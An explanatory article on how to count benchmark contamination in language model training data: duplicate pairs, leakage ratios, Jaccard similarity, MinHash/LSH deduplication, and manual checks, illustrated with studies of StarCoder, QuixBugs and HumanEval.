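# Counting benchmark contamination: duplicate pairs, leaked items and leakage ratios

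## Items, files and pairs: what a contamination search returns

Benchmark contamination is the presence of a benchmark's test questions in a language model's training data. Software engineering researchers often call it "data leakage". A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers, which evaluators give to many models to compare them. HumanEval, one of the most used, consists of 164 short programming problems, and a model's score is the share it solves. People use that score to predict how well the model will do on programming problems in general. If the 164 problems were already in the training data, perhaps with their solutions, the prediction will probably be too high.

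The error can be large enough to reorder a ranking. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models (models fresh from the first, general stage of training) by giving them solved examples and test questions from 20 benchmarks and letting them keep writing after they had answered. Some of the models reproduced other questions from the same test set word for word, with the right answers, though these questions were not in the prompt. The paper then recalculated each model's ordinary scores, marking every question it had reproduced as wrong. The average for ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, fell from 85.17 to 68.55, which moved it from first of the four to last. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base fell only from 77.95 to 76.48. Marking all those questions wrong is severe, since a model might have solved some of them anyway, but any leaks that the probe missed still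 raise its score.

A yes-or-no label tells evaluators very little about how much of a benchmark has leaked. Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2025), in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, define a dataset as partially contaminated when the model has seen at least one of its items, and as fully contaminated when it has seen all of them. A benchmark of 10,000 items therefore gets the same label whether one item has leaked or 9,999 have, which is why percentages are useful. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which describes a tool for searching very large text collections for exact strings, reports that 27.70% of the entries in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, are "dirty" in a web corpus named DCLM-baseline. Such percentages depend on the corpus as well as the benchmark. In ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, 32.6% of entries are dirty in DCLM-baseline, 17 times more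 than in an older corpus, the Pile.

A search of the training data returns a list of pairs, not a percentage, and somebody has to turn the pairs into a count.

### What goes into a pair

A pair consists of a *benchmark item* and a *training file*. A benchmark item is one test question or task that evaluators score on its own. Papers also call it a sample, an instance, an entry or an example. A training file is one unit of the *pre-training corpus*, the text and code from which a model learns in its first and largest stage of training. The term covers both source files of code and documents of web text. *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026), a paper on cleaning web text for training, checked about 62 million documents against nine benchmarks, and that is a small corpus by current standards.

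A search for identical strings misses copies in which somebody has reformatted the code, added a comment or renamed a variable. Two texts that differ only by small edits of this kind are *near-duplicates*. The usual way to look for them is to cut each text into pieces, treat the pieces as a set, and measure how much the two sets overlap. The *Jaccard similarity* is the number of pieces the sets share, divided by the number of different pieces in the two sets combined. It runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (the same set).

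Take two one-line tasks, "return the sum of two numbers" and "return the sum of three numbers". Each line has six different words. They share five of them (return, the, sum, of, numbers), and the two lines together use seven, so the Jaccard similarity is

5 / 7 ≈ 0.71.

Comparing single words ignores their order, so practical searches mostly cut the text into short runs. With runs of two neighbouring words, the same lines have five runs each. Of the seven distinct runs, the lines share three ("return the", "the sum", "sum of"), so the similarity drops to 3/7, or about 0.43. A similarity score therefore means little unless the reader knows the size of the pieces. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open language models, describes removing near-duplicate web pages from the corpus using runs of five tokens (words or pieces of words) and a target similarity of 0.80, then checking the hits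 again with runs of three.

A similarity score cannot establish whether two texts are equivalent. The two lines about sums score 0.71 on single words but describe different programs. Conversely, `return a + b` and `return x + y` do the same job if the function names its inputs to match, yet they share only two symbols out of six, a similarity of 0.33. A high score is therefore a reason for a closer look. A *candidate pair* is an item and a file that the automatic search has flagged as possibly the same. A *duplicate pair* is a candidate pair that a closer look has shown to be identical or equivalent. Everything from here on concerns duplicate pairs, so the count excludes pairs that the search never flagged. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on another family of open models, acknowledges that its search for overlapping runs of words will not find a benchmark item that somebody paraphrased or translated.

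Whoever does the counting decides what "equivalent" means. Fu and colleagues make this choice explicit with a function b(x, x′), which equals 1 when a researcher regards x and x′ as the same, by whatever criterion the researcher chooses, and 0 otherwise. The model has seen an item x if the training data contains at least one x′ with b(x, x′) = 1. Under this definition, copies after the first do not make the item any more contaminated.

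### Items on one side, files on the other

The easiest way to keep track of all this is a drawing. Put the benchmark items in a column on the left and the training files in a column on the right, and draw a line between an item and a file whenever the two form a duplicate pair. No line ever joins two items or two files. (Mathematicians call such a drawing a bipartite graph.)

Suppose a benchmark has five items, A to E, and the corpus has six files. Item A matches files 1, 2, 3 and 4. Item B matches file 5. Item C also matches file 4, perhaps because somebody pasted two solutions into the same script. Items D and E match nothing, and neither does file 6. The same information fits in a table, with a 1 for each matching pair.

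| | File 1 | File 2 | File 3 | File 4 | File 5 | File 6 | Copies per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Item B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Item C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Item D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Item E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Items per file** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | **6** |

There are six duplicate pairs. Three items have at least one line, and so do five files.

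*LessLeak-Bench* (Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues, 2025), a study of 83 software engineering benchmarks and the training data of the code model StarCoder, measures a benchmark's contamination by counting its leaked items. An item is leaked if it appears in at least one confirmed duplicate pair. The *leakage count*, written N_leak, is the number of leaked items in a benchmark. The *leakage ratio* is N_leak / N_total, where N_total is the number of items the benchmark contains. In the example, the leakage count is 3 and the leakage ratio is 3/5, or 60%.

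Each leaked item counts once because a benchmark score is an average over items, and a leaked item can distort it only through its own share of that average, however many files contain the item. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* uses the same rule, although no training files were available and it relied on model outputs instead. It divides the number of distinct reproduced examples by the size of the test set, so an example that appears in several outputs counts once. For that paper, the right-hand column of the drawing holds model outputs.

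People who clean a corpus also draw lines between matching texts, but they use the lines differently. The Olmo 3 developers link any two web documents that their search flags as similar, group the linked documents into clusters, check the similarities within each cluster, and keep the most recent version of each duplicate. In that procedure, a cluster stands for one text. In the five-item example, the lines form two clusters, one connecting A and C through file 4 and the other connecting B to file 5, but three items have leaked. A and C are different test questions that share a file, so counting clusters would miss one of them.

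### How the counts constrain each other

P is the number of duplicate pairs, L is the leakage count, F is the number of matched files and N is the number of items in the benchmark. In the example, P = 6, L = 3, F = 5 and N = 5.

Every pair is a single 1 in the table, and it sits in exactly one row and exactly one column. Adding up the rows therefore gives the same total as adding up the columns:

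P = 4 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 6 (copies per item)

P = 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 6 (items per file)

This holds for any table, and it is a handy check on published figures when a paper gives both breakdowns.

The leakage count L can never exceed the number of pairs P, because each leaked item has at least one 1 in its row and so contributes at least one pair. A leaked item with c copies adds c to P but only 1 to L, so P − L is the sum of c − 1 over all leaked items. In the example, this difference is 3, all of it due to item A. P and L are equal exactly when every leaked item has a single copy.

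The number of pairs can't exceed the number of leaked items just because two items match the same file. If A had matched only file 4, A and C would still share a file, but there would be three pairs, three leaked items and two matched files.

Zhou and colleagues explain the gap in much the same way. One benchmark item may occur several times in the pre-training data, for instance because different repositories contain an identical function, so "the Leakage Count is occasionally smaller than the number of duplicate pairs". For SWE-Bench-verified, a set of 500 software issues from GitHub, they confirmed 53 duplicate pairs and 53 leaked items, so each leaked item had one copy. For QuixBugs, a set of 40 small programs with one bug each, they confirmed 84 pairs, but the leakage count is 40.

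The number of pairs alone is therefore a poor guide to the leakage ratio. Six pairs in a five-item benchmark could mean that one item has six copies, for a ratio of 20%, or that all five items have leaked, one of them twice, for a ratio of 100%. Dividing pairs by items gives 6/5, or 120%, which is not a share of the items. Knowing the number of matched files narrows the range somewhat. L leaked items and F matched files can form at most L × F pairs, so if there are P pairs, L must be at least P / F. With six pairs and five matched files, at least two items have leaked.

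There can be more leaked items than matched files, or fewer. The example has five files and only three items because A has so many copies. A corpus in which a few long documents each contain many questions would have more items than files, and one web page that reprints a whole practice exam is enough to cause this. Gowtham and colleagues may have met such a case. They found 243 documents that overlapped with their nine benchmarks, and 517 "contaminated evaluation instances". For MMLU alone, the counts were 117 documents and 322 instances. If an instance is a distinct item, there are more than twice as many leaked items as matched files. But they do not say whether an item that appears in two documents counts as one instance or two. If it counts as two, the 517 are pairs, and the number of leaked items could be a good deal lower.

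Their document counts for the nine benchmarks add up to 255, twelve more than the stated total of 243 unique documents. This is probably because some documents matched items from more than one benchmark and were counted under each. *MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on building medical language models, likewise notes that one row of training data may overlap with more than one benchmark, so adding up the removals for each benchmark can give a total larger than the number of rows actually removed. Counts of leaked items can mostly be added across benchmarks, since an item usually belongs to only one. SWE-Bench-verified is an exception because it is a subset of SWE-Bench.

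The average number of copies per leaked item is P / L. In the example it is 6/3 = 2, although A has four copies and B and C have one each. An average of exactly 1, as for SWE-Bench-verified, is a special case in which every leaked item must have one copy, because none can have fewer. For QuixBugs the average is 84/40 = 2.1. That could mean 36 programs with two copies each and four with three, or 39 programs with one copy each and one with 45. The leakage ratio would be 100% in both cases.

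## Why one item has many copies in the training data

Public code was full of copies before anyone trained a language model on it. In 2017, Lopes and colleagues searched 4.5 million projects on GitHub. *On Inter-dataset Code Duplication and Data Leakage in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that about 70% of the code they searched consisted of clones of earlier files. Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022) found even more repetition when they built *The Stack*, the collection from which StarCoder's training data later came. The 137.36 million repositories they downloaded contained 51.76 billion files but only 5.28 billion distinct ones, so each distinct file occurred almost ten times on average.

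Most files are far from that average. Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, looked for near-duplicates in ten research datasets whose creators had already taken steps to remove exact copies. Surplus copies still made up between 4.7% and 68.7% of the files. In nine of the ten datasets, the median group of duplicates had two files, while the average group had up to 4.4, so a few very large groups must have raised the average. Copies of benchmark items are probably distributed just as unevenly, so that many items have one or two copies and a few have a great many.

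### How copies arise

The simplest way to copy code on GitHub is to *fork* a repository, which puts a copy of the whole project under another account, where the new owner can change it. Kocetkov and colleagues avoided storing exact duplicates by comparing hashes, short fingerprints computed from a file's contents, so the unchanged files in a fork added nothing to their collection. An edited file has a new hash and counts as a new file. In *Name of the Stack v2*, Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to whole repositories to build a successor to The Stack. They kept only the latest version of each repository's main branch and dropped repositories with identical contents. This removes unchanged forks, but changing a single file gives a fork its own hash.

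People also download a project and upload it again as a new repository, which leaves no record of where it came from, or bundle one project's code inside another, usually because their program needs it to run. *Stack Overflow in Github* (2017), which compared Python code on GitHub with code on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, traced four of the ten most duplicated blocks on GitHub to one file in Python's standard library that had been copied into many other projects. People copy code to Stack Overflow too. One person posted a piece of the web framework Django there to show how it creates an anonymous user. Benchmark items taken from popular libraries can therefore match code in otherwise unrelated projects.

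Some copies are written independently. LeetCode is a website of programming exercises that many people use to prepare for job interviews, and thousands of them publish their solutions. The site gives everyone the same function name and inputs, and a short exercise has a limited number of sensible solutions, so two people can easily write equivalent programs without seeing each other's work. Zhou and colleagues found files matching APPS, a benchmark of problems from coding websites, in 36 repositories with "leetcode" in their names.

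Web text is also repetitive. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* reports that one 61-word sentence occurs more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used web corpus. Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, distinguish a test set that leaks whole from one whose questions are scattered among other documents, which can happen when the leak comes from several web pages. Their taxonomy also covers altered copies, such as a paraphrased question or an open-ended question that reappears in a multiple-choice test.

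Corpus builders also add copies. Lozhkov and colleagues converted Jupyter notebooks, documents that mix text with runnable code, into both plain scripts and a structured format, so one notebook can enter the training data twice. They also included the training questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, along with an expanded version with alternative solutions. The expanded version has 110,000 examples for roughly 7,000 questions, or about 15 each. No test questions leaked this way, but if a test question were included in such a collection, it would appear about 15 times.

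Synthetic data may have a similar effect. *UltraData-Code* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) turns selected code files into programming exercises, each with a task description, an analysis, a solution and tests. These exercises add up to about 150 billion tokens of new text. If one of the original files solves a benchmark problem, the exercise made from it could restate that problem in different words.

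### Which repositories supplied StarCoder's duplicates

Zhou and colleagues grouped their 1,950 confirmed pairs by the repository each training file came from and listed the 20 repositories with the most pairs. The last two rows of this table follow from their list by addition and subtraction.

| Source of the training files | Duplicate pairs | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| cragkhit/elasticsearch | 509 | 26% |
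| sgholamian/log-aware-clone-detection | 229 | 12% |
| PatrickShaw/QuixBugs | 92 | 5% |
| The next 17 repositories (9 to 37 pairs each) | 228 | 12% |
| All other sources (9 pairs or fewer each) | 892 | 46% |

The first three repositories supply 830 pairs, or 43% of the total. Eight of the next 17 have some form of "LeetCode" in their names, and most of the others mention exercises, algorithms or interview questions. Each source in the last row has at most nine pairs, so that row must cover at least about a hundred sources.

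The largest source, and the hardest to explain, is a repository under the account name "cragkhit". Zhou and colleagues attribute to it 504 leaked items of BigCloneBench, a collection of Java code for testing tools that detect copied code. They suspect that BigCloneBench drew some of its material from Elasticsearch, a search engine, as one of its 25,000 Java projects, but they could not check because a link was dead. There is another possible explanation. The account name is the handle of Ragkhitwetsagul, a researcher who works on finding copied code. One of the tools from that work, *Siamese*, runs on Elasticsearch and was evaluated on BigCloneBench. The repository may therefore contain benchmark files that somebody put there for testing. In that case the leak would be a re-upload of the benchmark and would have little to do with Elasticsearch's own code.

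The second repository probably belongs to Gholamian, who studied log messages, the notes that a running program writes about what it is doing. In *Borrowing from Similar Code*, Gholamian and Ward (2021) suggest where a program should write these notes by finding similar code that already writes them. They worked with seven open-source Java projects and released their data, so the repository may well include code from those projects. Its 229 pairs are also close to the 234 that Zhou and colleagues confirmed for LogBench-o and LogBench-t, two benchmarks on writing log messages.

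A repository can supply hundreds of pairs without containing many copies of any one item. The 509 pairs from cragkhit/elasticsearch involve at least 504 different items, so nearly all of them have a single copy there. The exercise repositories each supply only a few pairs, but the same items recur across them. In one Java part of CodeEditorBench, a benchmark built largely from such exercises, 43 leaked items account for 113 pairs.

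### QuixBugs and its two files per item

QuixBugs has 84 pairs for 40 items, probably mostly because it includes both a faulty and a corrected version of each program. According to the original repository's documentation, the 40 faulty Python programs are in the folder python_programs and the corrected versions are in correct_python_programs. If the PatrickShaw copy has the same layout, every item matches two files in it, which makes 80 pairs. Other copies of the same algorithms could easily account for the remaining four.

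The PatrickShaw repository has 92 pairs, more than the number of items in the QuixBugs benchmark, so at least eight of the pairs must involve items from other benchmarks. This is unsurprising because the programs are classic algorithms, such as quicksort and mergesort, that people often use as exercises.

A faulty program and its correction count as copies of one item, even though they behave differently, because QuixBugs tests whether a model can repair programs. The faulty version is the question and the corrected version is the answer, so a model trained on both files has trained on the question and its answer. Other copies of the material could have more than two files per item. *QuixBugs*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, mentions that the programming challenge behind it had several corrected versions of each Python program.

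### What deduplication removes

StarCoder's developers, like most teams that train code models, filtered near-duplicates out of their data. The pairs in the table remained after this filtering.

How much a filter removes depends on its threshold and on how it handles groups of similar files. In the 2022 version of The Stack, Kocetkov and colleagues treated two files as similar if their Jaccard similarity exceeded 0.85. They removed 38.6% of the files with permissive licences (those that let others reuse the code with few conditions) as near-duplicates. They required every file in a group to be similar to at least one file they kept, so several files could remain from a large group.

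Lozhkov and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.7 and kept one file per group, preferring repositories with many stars (users' bookmarks) and forks. *Granite Code Models* (2024) describes a similar filter for IBM's code models, with the same threshold. Tu and colleagues deliberately keep far more, about half of each group, rounded up, so a group of ten files shrinks to five. Even so, their filter cut about 6.6 billion files to 3.98 billion. Because it removes at most about half of each group, some 5.3 billion of the original files, or four fifths, must have had at least one near-duplicate.

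Removing copies from the training data can sharply reduce the number of duplicate pairs but barely reduces the number of leaked items, because an item with one remaining copy is still leaked. The small drop in leaked items occurs because the file that a filter keeps may resemble the item less closely than the files it deletes.

Some copies remain because they are never compared with each other. Tu and colleagues look for near-duplicates only among files with the same extension, so they do not compare a solution in a Python file with the same solution pasted into a page of notes. Lozhkov and colleagues did not deduplicate the ready-made text collections they added, which include Wikipedia, scientific papers and the small mathematics and coding sets.

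Measured similarity also depends on the length of the word runs compared. One QuixBugs program computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers in five lines. The faulty version ends with `return gcd(a % b, b)` and the corrected one with `return gcd(b, a % b)`. Ignoring punctuation and comments, the two versions share 11 of their 14 distinct two-word runs, a similarity of 0.79, but only 8 of their 14 distinct five-word runs, a similarity of 0.57. Zhou and colleagues searched with two-word runs and a threshold of 0.7, while Lozhkov and colleagues filtered with five-word runs and the same threshold. The search would therefore count the two versions as similar, and the filter would keep both.

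### Why a filter can keep two copies of the same item

Two copies can also survive when the search and the filter use the same pieces and threshold, because near-duplication is not *transitive*. A may be similar to B, and B to C, without A being similar to C.

Suppose a benchmark item has 17 pieces. File A contains all of them plus 7 others, perhaps because its author added a test at the end. File B contains the same 17 plus 7 different ones. Each file has a similarity to the item of

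17 / (17 + 7) = 17/24 ≈ 0.71.

The two files share the 17 original pieces, but together they contain 17 + 7 + 7 = 31, so their similarity to each other is

17/31 ≈ 0.55.

A search with a threshold of 0.7 matches both files to the item, but a filter with the same threshold keeps both. If a hundred people each add 7 pieces of their own to the item, each file has a similarity of 0.71 to the item but only 0.55 to any other file, so the filter keeps all hundred.

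There is a limit to how different two such files can be. The *Jaccard distance* is 1 minus the Jaccard similarity, and it obeys the *triangle inequality*: the distance from A to B is never greater than the distance from A to the item plus the distance from the item to B. If both files have a similarity to the item of at least 0.7, each distance is at most 0.3. The distance between the files is then at most 0.6, and their similarity is at least 0.4. With a general threshold t, the floor is

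1 − 2(1 − t) = 2t − 1.

To prove the inequality, we put all the pieces in a random order and note which piece of each set comes first. The chance that two sets have the same first piece equals their Jaccard similarity, because every piece in the combined sets is equally likely to come first, and it is first in both sets only if they share it. (MinHash, which all these filters use to estimate similarity, repeats this comparison over many random orders, 256 of them in The Stack.) If A and B have different first pieces, at least one of those pieces differs from the item's first piece. Each file's first piece differs from the item's at most 30% of the time, so the first pieces of A and B differ from each other at most 60% of the time.

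Files can reach the floor. If an item has 10 pieces and two files each lack a different three, each file's similarity to the item is 7/10. The files share four of the ten pieces, so their similarity to each other is exactly 0.4. When people only add material, as in the first example, the similarity between the files can't fall below about 0.54.

The formula also shows which copies a filter should catch. If two files each have a similarity of at least 0.85 to the item, their similarity to each other must be at least 2 × 0.85 − 1 = 0.7. A filter with a threshold of 0.7 should keep only one of them, provided that it compares them and estimates their similarity accurately. Most of the extra copies that survive will be the ones that people changed more.

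Many filters try to get around the problem by linking chains of similar documents into clusters, as the Olmo 3 developers did, and keeping one document from each cluster. *SEDD* (2025), a paper on speeding up deduplication, describes this as the standard procedure, and *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) applies it to multilingual text with a threshold of 0.8. In the example with 17 pieces, this works if the original function is in the corpus as a separate file, because that file links A to B and the filter keeps only one of the three. If the original is missing, A and B have no link and both stay. The benchmark item can't link them, because the filter compares training files only with each other.

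Following chains of duplicate pairs can also group documents that have nothing in common. *Introduction to Formal Concept Analysis and Its Applications in Information Retrieval* (2017) describes a check of about 10,000 pairs of web documents that a Russian test collection listed as near-duplicates. Following the links produced four large false groups of 50 to 60 documents each. Allamanis also treated similarity as transitive to save time, while acknowledging that it generally isn't, but found no loss of accuracy on code. Whole code files may be an easier case than web pages. Following chains removes more of the surviving copies of a benchmark item, but it risks deleting files that were not copies of anything.

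### One file that holds a whole test set

One file can also contain many items. This is perhaps the most natural kind of leak, because benchmark authors often publish all their questions and answers in a single file, and a program that collects web data may pick it up. Palavalli and colleagues treat this as the simplest case in their taxonomy. If a file contained all 164 HumanEval problems, it would form 164 duplicate pairs, one with each problem.

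A search based on Jaccard similarity would almost certainly miss that file. If the problems were equally long and had no pieces in common, each would make up 1/164 of the file, and its similarity to the file would be about 0.006. An item that a file contains in full reaches 0.7 only if it makes up at least 70% of the file's distinct pieces, so two items with nothing in common can't both reach it. More generally, the triangle inequality implies that two items that each have a similarity of at least 0.7 to the same file must have a similarity of at least 0.4 to each other.

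Zhou and colleagues compared each item with whole training files at a threshold of 0.7, so their method can find several items in one file only when the items resemble each other. They acknowledge that the automatic search may have missed some leaks, and a file with an entire test set is the kind it would miss. A search for shared strings, such as Infini-gram mini's, avoids this problem because the matching passage can be a small part of a long file. QuixBugs came out as 100% leaked because each program was in a separate file. If all 40 programs had been in one long file, Zhou and colleagues' search would probably have missed that copy.

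## Finding and confirming duplicate pairs

Zhou and colleagues compared about 109,000 benchmark items with StarCoder's training files. They compared each item only with files in its own language, so the number of comparisons for each language is the number of items multiplied by the number of files.

| Language | Benchmark items | Training files | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 46,000 | 12 million | 0.55 trillion |
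| Java | 42,000 | 20 million | 0.84 trillion |
| C and C++ | 21,000 | 14 million | 0.29 trillion |
| **Total** | 109,000 | 46 million | 1.7 trillion |

StarCoder trained on much more than this. *StarCoder* (2023), the report on the model, lists about 306 million files, including 31 million GitHub issues (discussions of bugs and requests), 21 million Markdown documents and 7.7 million commits (records of single changes to code). The search covered about 15% of the files, so it could not find a Python problem pasted into a Markdown document. It may also have missed part of SWE-Bench, whose items come from GitHub issues. Zhou and colleagues attribute SWE-Bench's leaks to the issues in the training data, but they report searching only the files in these languages. If so, their count leaves out any SWE-Bench text that StarCoder trained on in the 31 million issues.

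### How the search avoids most of the comparisons

At a microsecond each, 1.7 trillion comparisons would take about 20 days, nearly all of it spent on pairs with nothing in common. The search therefore needs a fast way to skip those pairs.

Zhou and colleagues cut each item and each file into runs of two tokens and used MinHash to shorten the resulting sets. Putting millions of runs into random orders would be slow, so programs imitate a random order with a hash function, which turns each run into an arbitrary-looking number. The run with the smallest number counts as the first. A hundred different hash functions give a hundred smallest numbers, which make up the text's *signature*. The probability that two signatures agree at any one position equals the Jaccard similarity of the texts, s.

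*Locality-sensitive hashing* divides each signature into b bands of r numbers and puts texts with an identical band into the same bucket. Only pairs that share a bucket go on to a proper comparison. *Finding Similar Items*, a chapter of the textbook *Mining of Massive Datasets* (2014), derives the chance that a pair gets that far:

- Two signatures agree on all r numbers of a given band with probability s^r.
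- They differ somewhere in that band with probability 1 − s^r.
- They differ somewhere in every one of the b bands with probability (1 − s^r)^b.
- They agree on at least one whole band with probability 1 − (1 − s^r)^b.

With 20 bands of five numbers each, two texts with a similarity of 0.8 agree on a given band about a third of the time. One matching band is enough for the search to find a pair, so it misses about one such pair in 3,000. Two texts with a similarity of 0.2 share at least one band 0.6% of the time.

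Developers choose very different values of b and r. *MegaMath* (2025), a paper on collecting mathematical text from the web, settled on 11 bands of ten numbers. The table applies the formula to that choice and four others. (*MegaMath* and *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* write the formula with b and r the other way round.)

| Bands and numbers per band | s = 0.6 | s = 0.7 | s = 0.8 | s = 0.9 |
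|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 5 (*Finding Similar Items*) | 80% | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 14 of 8 (*Mix, MinHash, and Match*) | 21% | 56% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 11 of 10 (*MegaMath*) | 6% | 27% | 71% | 99% |
| 450 of 20 (*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*) | 2% | 30% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 17 of 15 (Tu and colleagues) | 1% | 8% | 46% | 98% |

The last row assumes that one shared band is enough. For some file types, Tu and colleagues require two or three, and requiring three lowers the chance of finding a pair with a similarity of 0.8 from 46% to 2%. A low chance makes sense for people cleaning a corpus, because they don't want to delete files that only look alike. People searching for leaks have more reason to worry about the pairs that never share a bucket.

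Zhou and colleagues do not report their values of b and r, so readers cannot work out from the paper how many similar pairs the search missed. It would miss 3% of the pairs exactly at the 0.7 threshold with the textbook's values, and 73% with *MegaMath*'s.

For every pair that shared a band, the program calculated the Jaccard similarity and flagged the pair if it exceeded 0.7. Zhou and colleagues chose this threshold and the two-token runs after small trials. StarCoder's own filter used the same threshold with runs of five, a combination taken from an earlier model. That model's report, *SantaCoder* (2023), describes the combination as a good balance between false positives and false negatives. Runs of two flag more pairs, including more false positives. *Finding Similar Items* gives the extreme case, in which the pieces are single characters and almost all web pages look similar. An automatic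 filter would delete good files because of such errors, but when people check every flagged pair, the errors mostly take up reviewers' time.

### Checking the flagged pairs by hand

The search left either 6,643 or 6,691 candidate pairs; Zhou and colleagues report both numbers. Eight people then labelled the pairs: three postdoctoral researchers, four doctoral students and a master's student, each with at least four years of programming experience. For each pair, two of them independently chose one of four labels.

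| Label | Meaning | Counts as a duplicate? |
|---|---|---|
| Not related | The texts are dissimilar | No |
| Related but not duplicates | Similar tasks, but different purposes | No |
| Semantically equivalent | The same function, with renamed variables, small additions or different syntax | Yes |
| Exact copies | Identical except for formatting or comments | Yes |

When the two disagreed, a third person decided. In the end, 1,950 pairs were duplicates, or about 29%.

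Three benchmarks account for 79% of all the rejected pairs. Two of them, both sets of Java code reviews, produced 1,787 flagged pairs with no duplicates, and the third, SWE-Bench, produced 2,175 flagged pairs with 221 duplicates. In the other 80 benchmarks, about 63% of the flagged pairs were duplicates. A study that skipped the manual check and multiplied every benchmark's flagged pairs by the overall rate of 0.29 would therefore badly misestimate the number of duplicates in most benchmarks.

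The annotators rarely disagreed. Zhou and colleagues measured this with *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of pairs on which two people agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa was 0.94 for the four labels and 0.96 for duplicate versus non-duplicate. If two people each marked 29% of the pairs as duplicates at random, they would agree on 0.29² + 0.71², or about 59%, of them. A kappa of 0.96 therefore means they agreed on about 98% of the pairs, which leaves a little over a hundred for the third person to settle.

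A high kappa is good evidence that the annotators understood the labels in the same way, but weaker evidence that their labels were correct, since two people can make the same mistake. It also covers only the pairs that the search flagged.

### A short function in a long file

The search misses a single function in a long file for the same reason that it misses a file with a whole test set. If 50 of a file's 500 distinct pieces come from a benchmark function that somebody pasted in, the Jaccard similarity is

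50 / 500 = 0.1.

The model has seen the whole function, but the similarity is far below the threshold.

*Containment* avoids this problem by dividing the number of shared pieces by the number of pieces in the item alone. In the example, containment is 50/50, or 1, however long the file is. But a file with tens of thousands of two-token runs may by chance include most of those in a simple function, scattered over unrelated code. Searches for containment therefore usually look for a long unbroken string.

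StarCoder's developers used string matching to remove benchmark problems from their training data. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), the report on the successor model, describes deleting every file that contained a solution or a docstring (the description at the top of a function) from HumanEval or MBPP, two sets of short Python problems. For the second model, they also ignored spaces and line breaks when matching, which they had not done for the first. A copy with different indentation could therefore have stayed in the first model's training data.

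Searches for long shared strings can miss short items. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* compared two ways of finding repeated text in LM1B, a collection of short news texts. Whole-text matching found a near-duplicate in the training set for 4.92% of the validation examples (texts held back for testing). A search for shared strings of at least 50 tokens marked only 0.019% of the validation tokens as repeated. The two percentages use different units, but the main reason for the gap is that 90% of the texts are shorter than 50 tokens. The string search would also miss a 40-token benchmark question, even if the corpus contained it word for word.

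Newer tools can find matching text inside a long document despite small changes. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that allows for replaced, inserted and deleted words, and usually takes less than 0.3 seconds on a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. The paper reports that the search finds contamination that existing approaches miss. Its matches still need checking, because words with related meanings also count as similar. "Gold medal" and "bronze medals" have a similarity of about 0.62 on its scale, but swapping one for the other would change the answer to many questions.

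### Two figures for HumanEval

The method can change the result a great deal. Zhou and colleagues found 3 of HumanEval's 164 problems in StarCoder's training data, or 1.8%. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) report an overlap of 8–18% across several corpora, but they searched only a small part of each.

| Corpus | Part searched | HumanEval problems found | Share of 164 |
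|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack | 4 GB | 31 | 18.9% |
| StarCoder's training data | 2.4 GB | 26 | 15.9% |
| RedPajama-Data-1T | 16 GB | 14 | 8.5% |

The figure comparable to 1.8% is therefore 15.9%, almost nine times as high. The 15.9% comes from searching about 0.3% of StarCoder's 816 GB, so searching the rest would probably have found more.

Yang and colleagues looked for *rephrased samples*, texts that restate a problem or solve it in another way. They convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning, and find the training texts closest to each problem. They then use GPT-4 to check whether any of these is a rephrasing. One HumanEval problem asks for the sum of the numbers from 1 to n, and its solution is one line, `return sum(range(n + 1))`. Yang and colleagues found a function that adds the same numbers in a loop in CodeAlpaca, a set of synthetic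 programming exercises. Ignoring punctuation, the description and the test line, the two functions share one two-word run out of 22, a similarity of about 0.05. Annotators using Zhou and colleagues' labels could well call the functions equivalent, but a search with a similarity threshold of 0.7 would exclude the pair before they saw it.

Some of the difference may also come from GPT-4 accepting too many pairs as duplicates. Yang and colleagues tested it on 100 rephrased pairs and 100 random pairs, and its F1 score, which combines missed pairs and false alarms, was 0.995 out of 1 on Python code. But random pairs are easy to reject. In a real search, GPT-4 judges the closest texts in the corpus, and many of these will be related but different. In one match between HumanEval and RedPajama, both functions convert a number to another base. Whether they count as the same program depends on how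 strict the judge is, because given zero, the HumanEval solution returns an empty string and the other function returns "0".

Rephrasings are worth counting because training on them can greatly raise a model's score. CodeLlama 13B solved 36.0% of HumanEval before Yang and colleagues trained it on rephrased versions of the problems, and 81.1% afterwards. That training exposed the model to rephrased problems much more heavily than one rewritten solution among 306 million files would, so the result doesn't establish how much StarCoder gained from the 26 problems. But a leakage ratio of 1.8% is clearly compatible with many more problems having leaked in another form.

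### Ignoring phrases that are too common

String searches also match text that isn't specific to one question. Yang and colleagues give the example of two different group theory questions with the same four answer options, from "True, True" to "False, True". A search for runs of ten words can match the options and flag the questions as duplicates. Licence notices and standard instructions also cause false matches.

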